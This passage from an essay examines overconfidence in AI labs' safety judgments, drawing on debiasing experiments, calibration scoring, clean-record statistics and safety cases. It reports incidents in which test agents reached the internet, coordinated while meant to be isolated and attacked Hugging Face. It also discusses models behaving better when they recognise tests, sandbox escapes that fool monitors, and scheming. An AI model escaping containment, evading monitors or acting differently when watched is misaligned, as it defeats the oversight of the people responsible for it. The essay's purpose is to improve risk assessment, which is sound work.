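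Outside reviews are still optional in some cases. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested one for Anthropic's August 2026 report but did not.

### Reporting bias and hindsight

Even a long list of incidents would not show that labs are overconfident. Suppose one lab makes 1,000 safety judgments and correctly gives each a 1% chance of failure. Another makes only 100 and also states 1%, but the true chance is 10%. Each lab would have about ten failures, so a newspaper reader would see similar records, though the first lab's estimates are accurate and the second's are ten times too low. To tell the labs apart, the reader would need to know how many judgments were not followed by a failure, which companies rarely report.

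Failures missing from the record make labs look better than they are, while missing successes have the opposite effect. OpenAI's agents reached the internet in May, and outsiders learned of it only because a much larger incident in July led to an investigation. AISI is now auditing its past tests for similar behavior it may have overlooked.

Searching all the records can reduce both problems. After its four incidents, Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This result is far more informative than the four incidents alone, although it relies on Claude to detect misconduct by other copies of Claude.

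Hindsight also distorts these comparisons, because people who know how something ended tend to think it was easier to predict than it was. Testers' comments that a model "felt" off look like a clear warning now, but their value as a warning depends on how many earlier updates drew the same comments and turned out fine. If testers say this about every release, OpenAI had little reason to listen. Likewise, if a security team gets 200 alerts a year and only two are serious, someone who never stops a test will be right 99% of the time, and the public will hear only about the two serious ones.

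This defense works less well for June 27, when on-call staff advised against stopping the run. By then, responders had already linked the alert to agents that were communicating when they should have been isolated. This was direct evidence that the isolation had failed, rather than one unexplained alarm among hundreds, and people could see it as a reason to stop without knowing about Hugging Face.

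The accounts also come from people who know how events turned out and have a stake in how others see them. A company looks better if it failed because of unknown software flaws than if it ignored a warning. None of the accounts includes a probability that staff wrote down beforehand, so readers have to infer the staff's confidence from their actions. Someone who restarts a test could think the chance of another breach is one in a thousand or one in ten.

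The wording of published risk reports creates the same difficulty. A "very low" risk could mean 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, which is roughly how far apart NASA's engineers and managers were in their estimates of the Shuttle's risk. If no catastrophe follows, both readings will seem correct.

### A record that would allow a real test

To find out whether developers overrate their control, researchers would need numerical predictions that staff recorded before the result, about events that an outsider could verify. For example, staff could write "There is a 5% chance that any agent in this test will reach an outside address before Friday" instead of "The sandbox is secure," which can't be scored. The record would have to include every such prediction, or a random sample, so that tests without breaches count too. Someone other than the person who made the prediction should decide what happened,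 after a search thorough enough to find breaches that the monitoring missed.

The record of predictions would also have to be long. Suppose a lab gives each of 100 tests a 5% chance of a breach. If the lab is right, about five breaches should occur, and the chance of ten or more is only 3%. If the true risk is 10%, the chance of ten or more is about 55%, so a cutoff of ten breaches would miss this twofold underestimate almost half the time. With 300 tests, the expected numbers are 15 and 30, and a cutoff of 22 breaches would detect the underestimate about 95% of the time, with roughly a 5% risk of a false alarm.

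These figures assume independent tests. If one overlooked flaw affects fifty tests in the same week, those tests are closer to one piece of evidence than to fifty. Similarly, the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face are evidence of one failure of isolation, not 700.

A record of developers' safety predictions and their outcomes could cover events more frequent than catastrophes, such as how often a filter fails, whether an agent leaves its sandbox, or how many hours staff take to notice a problem. It could not directly test predictions about catastrophes, which are too rare and too harmful to wait for enough cases to count. Developers who predict the more frequent events accurately might still be wrong about catastrophes, but consistently underestimating how often filters fail or how long staff take to notice would be a bad sign.

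If developers consistently underestimated the risk of failure, that would show overconfidence, but not its cause. To identify the cause, researchers would need to record who made each prediction, whether they had built the safeguard, what evidence they had seen and what they stood to gain from a good result. They would also need predictions for the same test with the safeguard switched off. Suppose a developer expects 2% of runs to end in a breach with a firewall and 40% without it. She therefore expects the firewall to prevent 38 breaches in every 100 runs. If the lab then measures 2% and 4%, the firewall prevented only 2 breaches per 100 runs, so she overestimated its effect by a factor of 19 even though her forecast for runs with the firewall was exactly right.

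## Experiments on reducing the bias

A developer who has never run her model without its firewall has to guess how much the firewall contributes, and she may overestimate it. Psychologists have tried to correct this kind of error by teaching people to compare what happens with and without an action. Other psychologists have tried to make people less sure of their beliefs in general, which might also help developers, but most of these psychologists did not measure the illusion of control.

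### Teaching people to make the comparison

Barberia, Blanco and colleagues (2013), in *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions*, trained teenagers at a technology summer camp for about 80 minutes. Instructors began with a trick, attaching a small bar of ordinary ferrite, an iron-based material, to each teenager's wrist and explaining in scientific jargon that it stimulated the nervous system. The teenagers solved mazes while wearing it, and the instructors told them that earlier users had felt especially quick. The teenagers then did exercises in strength, stability and flexibility, each time first without the bar and then with it, so practice and warming up could improve the second attempt.

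Next, the instructors taught the teenagers how to test a claim like this. They explained that an herb isn't proven to work just because 80% of people who take it feel better, since someone who takes it for every headache never finds out how often headaches go away by themselves. In another example, a fertilized farm got more rain than the untreated farm it was compared with, so the weather could explain the difference. Finally, the instructors asked the teenagers whether the tests of the ferrite bar had been fair, and revealed that the bar did nothing.

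The researchers measured the effect with the doctor task from the repeated-trial experiments, using 40 fictitious patients for each of two drugs. One drug was useless, since 75% of patients recovered with or without it. The other raised the recovery rate from 12.5% to 75%. The comparison group did this task before the training instead of after it.

| | Untrained (29 people) | Trained (31 people) |
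|---|---|---|
| Rating of the useless drug (correct answer: 0) | 62 | 31 |
| Rating of the drug that worked | 70 | 72 |
| Share of patients who got the useless drug | 75% | 56% |

The ratings of the drug that worked matter because the trained teenagers had just learned that their instructors had fooled them. If this had merely made them suspicious, they would have rated both drugs lower.

Martínez, Matute and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, tested a similar session on 1,668 pupils, aged about 14, in 40 Spanish schools. Instructors trained by the researchers used a metal ring instead of the ferrite bar, and 90% of the pupils in their sessions believed it worked at least a little. The comparison classes had an equally long workshop on astronomy and space travel. Afterwards, pupils who had taken the session rated the useless drug lower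 than the comparison pupils did and gave it to fewer patients (52.8% compared with 65.5%). The two groups' ratings of the effective drug did not differ significantly.

The training's effect on ratings of the useless drug was 0.48 immediately afterwards and 0.27 six months later. Martínez and colleagues label these figures *d*, which usually means a difference in standard deviations, but their test statistics match a rank correlation. If so, in randomly chosen pairs of one trained and one untrained pupil, the untrained pupil has the stronger illusion 74% of the time right after the training and 63% of the time six months later. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

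In the later test, pupils imagined they were scientists injecting hostile aliens to make them harmless, so the trained pupils applied what they had learned to a new subject, although the task had the same structure. Trained pupils gave the injection on 60.2% of trials and untrained pupils on 65.5%, so much of the change in behavior had faded.

The six-month result is weaker evidence than the immediate one. It comes from only ten schools and compares 257 trained pupils with 96 from classes that had not taken part before. The trained pupils had done a similar computer task once, so practice could explain some of their advantage. In the first trial, the researchers had to assign whole classes at random because pandemic rules kept classes apart. Pupils in the same class share teachers and talk to each other, so 1,668 of them provide less information than 1,668 people assigned individually, but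 the immediate effect is large enough that this probably doesn't matter much.

### Motivation or information

The training might work because it teaches people what to compare, or because being fooled by a ring makes them want to be more careful. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025), in *Reducing the causal illusion*, tested motivation and information separately. In two online experiments with 200 and 199 people, they offered some participants a bonus of up to £2, on top of a £1 payment, for rating a useless drug accurately. The bonus had no detectable effect, whether they announced it just before the rating or before the first patient. In the first experiment, the ratings were about six times as likely if the bonus made no difference as if it made one, and in the second, about five times as likely.

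The third experiment had 200 participants and paid no bonus. Some participants read that their goal was to find out whether the drug worked, that people often misjudge this, and that they should compare recoveries with and without it. These participants gave the drug less often and rated it lower than the others did. The improvement was clear only among people with a large budget for the drug, who used it most without these instructions.

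Information therefore seems to help more than payment. But the instructions also changed the goal, which for the other participants was to cure as many patients as possible. Everyone in the bonus experiments had that goal, which discourages leaving patients untreated to see what happens. An engineer rewarded for having no incidents has a similar reason not to switch a safeguard off, even if she wants to know whether it works.

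Instructions on how often to act can also help. In Matute's 1996 experiment, the people who judged their control accurately had also been advised to act on about half the trials. Splitting trials evenly between acting and not acting gives the most precise comparison. Suppose 75% of patients recover whatever the doctor does, and she sees 100 of them. If she treats 50, her estimate of the drug's effect has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. If she treats 90, it rises to about 14 points, because she has only ten untreated patients for comparison.

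Advice to act less often can backfire when people think their action causes something bad. Matute and colleagues describe an experiment in which unpleasant outcomes seemed to follow people's actions but were independent of them. Asking people to act less, and warning them about other possible causes, made their illusion stronger. Someone who believes that row 13 is unlucky would need to sit there more often to find out that it's harmless. Likewise, a team that rarely runs a new monitor because it suspects the monitor of causing crashes needs more runs with it on.

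#### Explaining how experiments work

A short text about scientific method can reduce illusions of causality. Chow, Goldwater and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality*, gave some participants one screen of text on why medical trials compare treated patients with untreated ones. In a second experiment, they added three short examples of drug companies' claims for people to assess. They analysed data from 245 participants in the first experiment and 258 in the second. When patients appeared one at a time, the instructions reduced the illusion by leading people to give the drug less often. When people saw all the results on one screen, the instructions improved their judgment directly. But illusions remained when recovery was common.

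In *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients*, however, Barreiro, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia (2025) did not reduce the bias. They told some participants that a coin toss decided who got a drug, which should have made it clear that the treated and untreated patients were alike in other ways. This made no difference to ratings of the useless drug, which averaged 54.5 among participants told about the coin toss and 52.5 among the others. In a second experiment, they explained the purpose of random assignment and included only people who had understood it, but the result was the same. Each experiment had 260 participants.

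In the first of these experiments, 58% of participants credited the treated patients' recoveries to both the drug and another cause, such as natural recovery. They gave the drug some of the credit even though they knew that patients could recover without it. Telling people which two numbers to compare therefore seems more useful than assuring them that the comparison is fair.

The full training may help even people who can't choose when the action is taken. *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* reports that versions of it for undergraduates reduced the illusion both when students chose who got the drug and when they only watched. This would matter for a review board that reads a record of incidents but had no control over when the safeguard was on.

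### Other causes and longer series

People might overestimate their own influence less when they can see another possible cause. In *Fighting the Illusion of Control*, Vadillo, Matute and Blanco (2013) asked 20 students to stop unpleasant flashes on a screen by moving a joystick that had no effect. Half the students saw a burst of asterisks just before the flashes stopped each time. They rated their influence at 34.5 out of 100, compared with 67 for students who saw no asterisks.

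This result is fragile because each group had only ten students. Both groups also still overrated their influence. The type of information may matter too. In an earlier experiment that Vadillo and colleagues describe, warning people that they might have no control made no difference. A filter's builders might likewise learn little from a warning that the model could be refusing dangerous requests by itself, but more from a screen that shows each refusal next to the filter's blocks. Nobody seems to have tested this.

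People may also judge chance better when they think about many rounds instead of one. Jonathan Koehler, Brian Gibbs and Robin Hogarth tested this in *Shattering the Illusion of Control* (1994) by comparing single gambles with repeated ones. *Skill element in decision making under uncertainty* notes that the illusion was weaker when the gambles were repeated. A person can imagine a single roll of a die going her way, but if she pictures a hundred rolls, she is more likely to think about how often each number comes up.

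This seems to contradict the experiments with buttons and drugs, where people developed strong illusions over dozens of trials. The results probably differ because gamblers with dice can work out the odds for the whole series, while people in the other experiments had to infer them from one result at a time. Asking engineers how many of the next 100 tests will end in a breach might therefore help if they already know roughly how often breaches happen. It would help less if their only evidence were several weeks without a breach.

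### Considering the opposite

The methods above address control directly. One of the simplest ways to address overconfidence more broadly is to look for reasons why one's first answer might be wrong. In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had people answer general knowledge questions and say how sure they were. People's calibration improved when they wrote down reasons against their chosen answer, but not when they wrote down reasons for it.

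In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked some people to consider whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result, and told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The first instruction reduced bias more, perhaps because people who try to be fair usually think they already are.

*A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs* (Barberia, Tubau and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of this strategy on causal illusions as part of a class for psychology students. Of the 106 students, 47 had the training before they were tested for the illusion. In the training, they first took a fake personality test that gave everyone the same vague description. They then had to discover the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6 by proposing other sets of three. People typically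 guess that the numbers rise by two and try sets that fit the guess, such as 8-10-12. The real rule is that the numbers increase, so trying 1-2-3 would reveal the mistake.

After the instructors explained these errors, trained students were less prone than untrained students to the illusion that a useless drug worked. The exercises were about personality and numbers, so the students applied the lesson to a different kind of problem. But they took the test in the same session, so we don't know whether the effect lasts. The training also combined several elements, so we can't tell how much considering the opposite contributed. The students also became less inclined to believe in precognition, but this is weak evidence of a wider benefit because precognition was one of eight kinds of paranormal belief that the researchers measured.

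The best evidence that such training affects realistic decisions comes from Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge's *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019). They gave 290 graduate students a single training session on confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. As part of their courses, the students solved a business case modeled on the decision to launch the Challenger, without knowing it was connected to the training. Students who were trained before solving the case were less likely to choose the solution that matched the risky launch. Course schedules determined who was trained first, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomized trial.

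### Calibration training with feedback

In calibration training, people state probabilities, learn what happened, and see how far off they were. Someone who says "90%" about 40 answers and gets 28 right learns that she should have said 70%. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested this in *Training for Calibration* (1980). Participants made 200 judgments in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after each session. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost entirely after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to two others. A three-session version had similar results.

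Training on probability has also improved forecasts of real events. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Welton Chang and colleagues analyzed four years of forecasting tournaments, in which volunteers estimated the chances of political and economic events. The organizers randomly assigned some volunteers to a training module that took less than an hour. It taught them, among other things, to start from a set of similar past cases, called a reference class. Trained volunteers scored 6% to 11% better than untrained ones, and the benefit lasted through a tournament of many months.

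The forecasters applied their training to questions they had not seen before, as an AI developer would have to do. They also received regular scores, so practice may have helped maintain the benefit. Friedman's two-minute training of security officials improved scores by a similar amount, but there was no evidence that the benefit lasted.

All these methods depend on having answers to check judgments against, which labs have for filters but rarely for whether a model would resist being shut down. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's results suggest that good calibration on filters might not carry over to judgments about shutdown.

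### Premortems

In a premortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and then explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the method as a way for team members to raise doubts before a project starts. Someone who would hesitate to criticize a plan may find it easier to explain an imaginary failure, since everyone else is doing the same.

Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (2010). They asked 178 people to evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered people's confidence in the plan more than other methods, such as listing the plan's pros and cons. But the researchers could not check whether the lower confidence was more accurate. If the plan was good, the premortem could have made people's judgments worse. The experiment also didn't test whether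 the effect lasted or carried over to other plans.

Klein has written that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes, citing *Back to the Future* (1989), by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. That study compared the explanations people gave for imagined events, so it could not establish that more of them were correct. A premortem may still be worthwhile if it produces a list of possible failures that a team can test, even if nobody's confidence becomes more accurate.

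### Accountability

People may think more carefully if they know they will have to explain themselves. But if they know what the audience thinks, they can simply agree with it, and if they have already made up their minds, they may spend their effort on defending the decision. Philip Tetlock and Jae Il Kim tested the effect of timing in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (1987) by asking people to predict how others had answered a personality test. Those who learned before reading the evidence that they would have to justify their predictions were more accurate and less overconfident. Those who learned it afterwards did not improve.

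In their review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thinking only under specific conditions. The audience should be well informed, care about accuracy, and care more about how people reached a judgment than whether it turned out well. The people being held accountable should also not know the audience's views. An executive who has already announced a release date meets almost none of these conditions, so a safety team reporting to that executive would be accountable mainly for reaching the answer the executive wants.

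Most of these experiments lasted a single session, and they don't show that people keep thinking self-critically once nobody is questioning them. Accountability may therefore have to be a permanent part of a decision process, unlike training, which people can complete once.

### The bias blind spot

People often see bias in others but not in themselves. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this the bias blind spot in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002). In one of their studies, students rated themselves against their peers on various traits and then read that people tend to rate themselves too favorably. Most still said that their own ratings were accurate or too modest.

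One explanation for the bias blind spot is that people judge their own bias by introspection and other people's by their behavior. An engineer who asks herself whether she is biased remembers weighing the evidence honestly, and a mistaken belief in her own control would feel the same to her as a correct one. When a colleague defends his own filter, she can see that he built it and may be biased toward it. The blind spot can also be a form of overplacement, the mistaken belief that one is better than others. If most people rate themselves as less biased than the median person, some of them must be wrong.

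Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found in *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012) that people who did better on tests of thinking ability were no less prone to the bias blind spot. In 2015 Scopelliti and colleagues found that people with a stronger blind spot responded less well to training to reduce another bias. A company that offers voluntary training might therefore attract few of the people who need it most, and those who attend might learn the least from it.

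Barberia and Martínez began their sessions with the magic ring trick because of the blind spot. Matute and colleagues suspected that showing people their own error might be critical to the training's success. But Martínez and colleagues note that later research found adults did not always need this step. They kept it for teenagers partly because pupils enjoyed it. A lab training its staff could probably leave it out.

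### Ranking the methods

The table ranks the methods by how well experiments support them, with the strongest first.

| Method | Best evidence | Longest follow-up | Transfer to other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training people to compare results with and without an action | Martínez and colleagues: 1,668 pupils | Six months | To a new story with the same structure |
| Probability training with scored forecasts | Chang and colleagues: four years of tournaments | Many months | To new questions about world events |
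| Brief instructions on what to compare | Chow and colleagues: 245 and 258 people | Same session | Untested |
| Considering the opposite | Sellier and colleagues: 290 graduate students | After the training session | To a realistic business case |
| Accountability to an audience with unknown views | Tetlock and Kim, supported by a review | Mostly the same session | Uncertain |
| Showing another possible cause | Vadillo and colleagues: 20 students | Same session | Untested |
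| Thinking about a series of gambles | Koehler and colleagues | Same session | Uncertain |
| Premortem | Veinott and colleagues: 178 people | Same session | Untested |

Training in comparison ranks first because it has the largest trial and reduced the illusion without making people reject a drug that worked. Probability training is a close second. Its tests on real events are more realistic, but they measured general accuracy, not beliefs about control. The premortem ranks last because its main trial measured only confidence. Payment for accuracy, a warning alone and an explanation of random assignment had no detectable effect on illusory control.

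The results for pupils and students may not apply to AI researchers, most of whom already know what a control group is and might learn little from a lesson on it. But Barreiro's participants understood random assignment and still failed to use it, and a researcher could make the same mistake when judging a safeguard she has worked on for a year. A lab could test whether the training helps by giving it to half of its safety teams, chosen at random, and then asking all the teams to predict how often their systems will fail with each safeguard on and with it off.

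## What the evidence implies for risk assessment in AI labs

No published experiment seems to have tested whether changing how an AI lab assesses risk makes its safety judgments more accurate. But some changes make sense even if developers have no illusion of control. For example, a team that never switches a safeguard off lacks the data to measure its effect. Simple statistics also show that a clean record can prove little and that a team should retest the option that looks best. The evidence is weaker for scoring predictions, questioning experts in a structured way and writing down counterarguments, because it comes from experiments with students, forecasters and officials rather than AI developers.

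### Testing with a safeguard removed

A company can find out what an always-on safeguard does by switching it off in a contained test. If it has several safeguards, it needs to test them in different combinations. Suppose a company has trained a model to refuse dangerous requests and also filters the model's answers. It sends the same 1,000 dangerous requests to four versions of the system, one with both safeguards, two with only one of them, and one with neither, and counts the harmful answers that get through.

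| | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| With refusal training | 5 | 15 |
| Without refusal training | 100 | 800 |

Switching off the filter in the normal system lets through only 10 more harmful answers per 1,000, a contingency of one percentage point. If attackers find a way around the refusal training, the filter stops 700 of 800 harmful answers per 1,000, a contingency of 70 percentage points. A team that compared the filter on and off only in the normal system would miss this larger effect and might conclude that the filter hardly matters.

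Tests with reduced safeguards can be dangerous. OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. A team that removes an inner safeguard for a test therefore needs stronger containment than usual. It can test that containment in a decoy network, where an escape would not reach real systems.

A team can more easily measure what a filter prevents by taking requests it blocked in the real product, giving them to an unfiltered copy of the model in a sandbox, and counting the harmful answers. If 400 blocked requests produce only 30 harmful answers, the filter prevented about 30, not 400.

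Training is harder to switch off, because the team has to train a second model without the part it wants to test. According to 卜's report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI wants its researchers to run ablation experiments after a model seriously misbehaves, removing one component at a time to see which one matters. Researchers could use the same method when training appears to have worked, to check whether it caused the result.

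Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) separates the "inherent" risk of a model without safeguards from the "residual" risk that remains once safeguards are in place. People in the repeated-trial experiments failed to make a similar comparison. But the two assessments can draw on different kinds of evidence, so the difference between them doesn't necessarily measure how much the safeguards reduce risk.

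### What a clean record can support

Suppose a lab runs a model in a sandbox *n* times and it never escapes. If the chance of escape on each run is *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives a 95% upper bound on the escape rate of p ≈ 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, or about 1,000 escapes in a million runs. The lab would need three million clean runs to bring the bound down to one in a million. A single escape in 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 1 in 630.

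The rule assumes that the runs are independent, that they resemble real use, and that staff would notice every escape. Each assumption can fail in a lab:

- If monitoring catches only half of all escapes, the bound doubles to 1 in 500.
- If the 3,000 runs used only 30 different set-ups, and a flaw in a set-up would let the model out every time, the record is closer to 30 trials. The bound is then about 10%.
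- If the model tried to escape in only 60 of the runs, the sandbox has passed 60 trials, and its failure rate per attempt could be about 5%. A later model that tries on every run would be far more dangerous than the clean record suggests.

A model that recognizes it is being tested may behave better than it does in real use, and repeating the same test would not solve that problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that this kind of awareness may be more common than the company believes.

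After 60 attempts with no escapes, the failure rate could still be as high as 5%. Engineers may have good reason to believe that the true rate is far below this upper bound, but then the written assessment should give that reason rather than rely on the clean record. Reporting the bound also leaves less room for an illusion of control than writing "we found no evidence of escape". In Blanco and Matute's experiment, students overrated their influence most clearly when the event they were trying to prevent was rare. Nobody seems to have tested whether stating a bound would have corrected them.

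### Retesting the option that looks best

Tong and colleagues found that people mostly fail to allow for the luck that raises the winner's score in a noisy comparison. A team that picks the best of several filters should therefore test it again on fresh attacks and report the second score.

The fresh attacks are a fair test only the first time they are used. If the team adjusts the filter after the second test and runs the same attacks again, it is choosing a filter partly for how well it blocks those attacks too. One solution is to have someone outside the team keep a set of attacks hidden from the team and use it only on the final version.

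When a lab tests how dangerous a model is, the highest score from several attempts can be the right one to report, because an attacker can also try many times. The best of 100 attempts measures a real danger if attackers would make about 100 attempts. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which a model attempts a task several times and evaluators take the best result. Google DeepMind points out that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing them.

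The argument for retesting is as strong as the argument for the 3/n rule, because both follow from probability theory. Only the size of the benefit from retesting is uncertain, and a lab can measure it by comparing its first and second scores.

### Predictions that can be scored

To learn whether its staff are overconfident, a lab has to ask them for probabilities before an evaluation. Suppose an evaluator says that each of 20 sandbox tests has a 5% chance of a breach, and three tests end in one. Her Brier score, the measure Friedman used for security officials, is

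[17 × (0.05 − 0)² + 3 × (0.05 − 1)²] / 20 = 0.1375

If she had said 15% each time, she would have scored 0.1275, which is slightly better (lower is better). But 20 tests are too few to show that she was overconfident. Even if the true chance of a breach were 5%, about 7.5% of 20-test series would have three or more breaches.

The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honest forecasts. If a forecaster believes the chance of an event is 20% and states *q*, her expected score is 0.2(q − 1)² + 0.8q², which is lowest when *q* is 20%. But other incentives can be stronger. If a lab postpones any test with a forecast above 5%, people who want the test to go ahead will write 4%.

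The score also penalizes forecasters too little for underestimating the chance of rare disasters. If a forecaster gives an event a 0.1% chance and it happens, she scores 0.998. A colleague who gave it 1%, ten times as high, scores 0.980, which is only slightly better. A logarithmic score separates them more clearly. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability each forecaster gave to what happened, which is 6.9 for her and 4.6 for him.

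Labs already make some predictions that they could score if they attached numbers. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards, at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward program combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gave a deadline of January 1, 2027, and a way to judge success. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, and it declared the goal complete on October 6. The prediction's Brier score, for which lower is better, would be 0.16 if "moderate confidence" meant 60% and 0.04 if it meant 80%.

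The ambiguity grows when an argument combines several verbal probabilities. According to Anthropic's August report, severe and pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about is "very unlikely", and if it exists, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. One reader might take these phrases to mean 1% and 75%, for a risk of 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.25%. Another might take them to mean 5% and 55%, for a risk of 0.05 × 0.45 = 2.25%, nine times as much. A report that uses such phrases needs to include the range of numbers each one covers.

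The evidence for scoring forecasts is fairly good when results arrive soon. Forecasters in Chang and colleagues' tournaments received regular scores, and those with probability training stayed more accurate than those without it for months. The evidence is weaker for judgments about catastrophe, because calibration carried over only partly from one task to another in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments.

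### Experts and reference classes

Many safety judgments can't be checked quickly against results, so labs have to rely on expert opinion. In an ordinary meeting, the most senior person may speak first and others may keep their doubts to themselves. Structured expert elicitation is meant to prevent this. In the Delphi method, each expert privately gives an estimate and the reasons for it. An organizer circulates the answers anonymously, the experts revise their own, and the organizer combines the results.

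Suppose five people estimate the chance that a sandbox will leak at 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 30%. The median is 2%, but the 30% estimate may be the most useful, because the person who gave it may know something the others don't. If OpenAI had asked people across the company for private estimates and their reasons before restarting its tests in July, its leaders might have learned about the agents' message board.

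Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk analysis, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who judge their own uncertainty well. The organizer first asks the experts questions whose answers they don't know but the organizer knows or will soon learn. A lab could base these questions on unpublished results from its own past evaluations. Experts who were overconfident about those results would then get less weight when the lab assesses the actual risk, though people who predict test results well may not predict sabotage well.

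*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a version of the Delphi method that uses language models in place of human experts. This makes it practical to collect judgments many times. But models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different experience.

Experts also need a starting estimate, and basing it on a reference class of similar past projects counters the feeling that their own project is special. If 3 of a lab's last 25 new sandboxes leaked in their first month, the starting estimate for the next one is 12%. The team can lower it if the new sandbox has a real improvement, but it has to explain why the builders of the earlier ones, who presumably also thought they had improved something, were wrong.

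A reference class can mislead when the technology changes quickly. The UK AI Security Institute left its test agents connected to the internet partly because this had seemed acceptable with earlier models. The estimate also depends on which class is chosen, as in the dispute over whether unmanned rockets were a fair guide to the Shuttle's risk. A lab that can't settle such a dispute can report the estimates from several classes, and a wide spread would show that the risk can't be estimated precisely from the record.

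Some events, such as a model permanently escaping human control, have no precedent. Analysts can break such an event into steps that do have a record. Suppose agents find a hole in a sandbox in 10% of tests and, in separate tests, monitors miss 10% of escapes. If the two failures are independent, an agent would escape unnoticed 1% of the time. But a model clever enough to find a hole may also be good at fooling a monitor, in which case the figure could be as high as 10%. With no past cases of the whole event, the lab can't check which assumption is right.

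### Safety cases and their critics

A safety case is a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) report that six British industries use them, and work out what one might look like for advanced AI. The developer describes the system and where it will run, and lists unacceptable outcomes, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers. The developer then argues that each outcome is unlikely, first for each part of the system and then for the parts acting together. The developer might have to show, for example, that the chance of a catastrophe is below 0.1%.

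Clymer and colleagues distinguish four kinds of argument:

- *Inability*: the model could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions.
- *Control*: it could, but the safeguards prevent it.
- *Trustworthiness*: it could, but it reliably behaves as intended.
- *Deference*: credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

They expect developers to move from inability arguments to control and trustworthiness arguments as models become more capable. An inability argument depends little on the developer's own influence. Control and trustworthiness arguments depend on what the safeguards and training achieved, so an illusion of control would do more harm as models improve.

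Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She thinks engineers should instead look for ways it could be unsafe.

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 supports her criticism. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. Its recent safety case had missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot air duct. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people preparing the safety case had assumed, before they examined the evidence, that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for thirty years. They treated the safety case as paperwork.

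Defenders of safety cases reply that a good safety case includes the arguments against it, called defeaters. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* warns that developers who expect a model to be harmless may test it on tasks unlikely to bring out a dangerous ability, and recommends finding defeaters through organized debate. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters for a sample safety case. One unresolved defeater is that an AI may act faster than its overseers can respond, even if it is bad at hiding what it does. Another is that two supporting claims rest on the same testing method, so one flaw could undermine both.

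A lab can list hazards without resolving them. In the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft, the contractor left about 40% of the listed hazards open and another 30% unclassified, while giving the impression that the work was finished. Someone therefore needs the power to stop a project until its serious hazards are resolved.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding it for success. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Under the proposal, a colleague who didn't write the documentation looks for holes in it and independently assesses the risk in a dissent report. The training team has to respond, and each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. Clymer and colleagues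 go further and suggest that regulators review a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case, its argument that its models were unable to scheme (pursue hidden aims of their own). The reviewers found "important gaps and shortcomings", which they thought reflected the state of the field more than any failing specific to the company. They also worried that published criticism could discourage developers from sharing safety cases.

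The experiments on considering the opposite and on accountability give moderate support to both replies. But no study seems to have compared the accuracy of safety decisions made with and without a list of defeaters, in AI or elsewhere. The August Risk Report also contains a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which may catch errors that people miss but is not an independent reviewer of a report on Claude models.

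### What current frameworks and laws require

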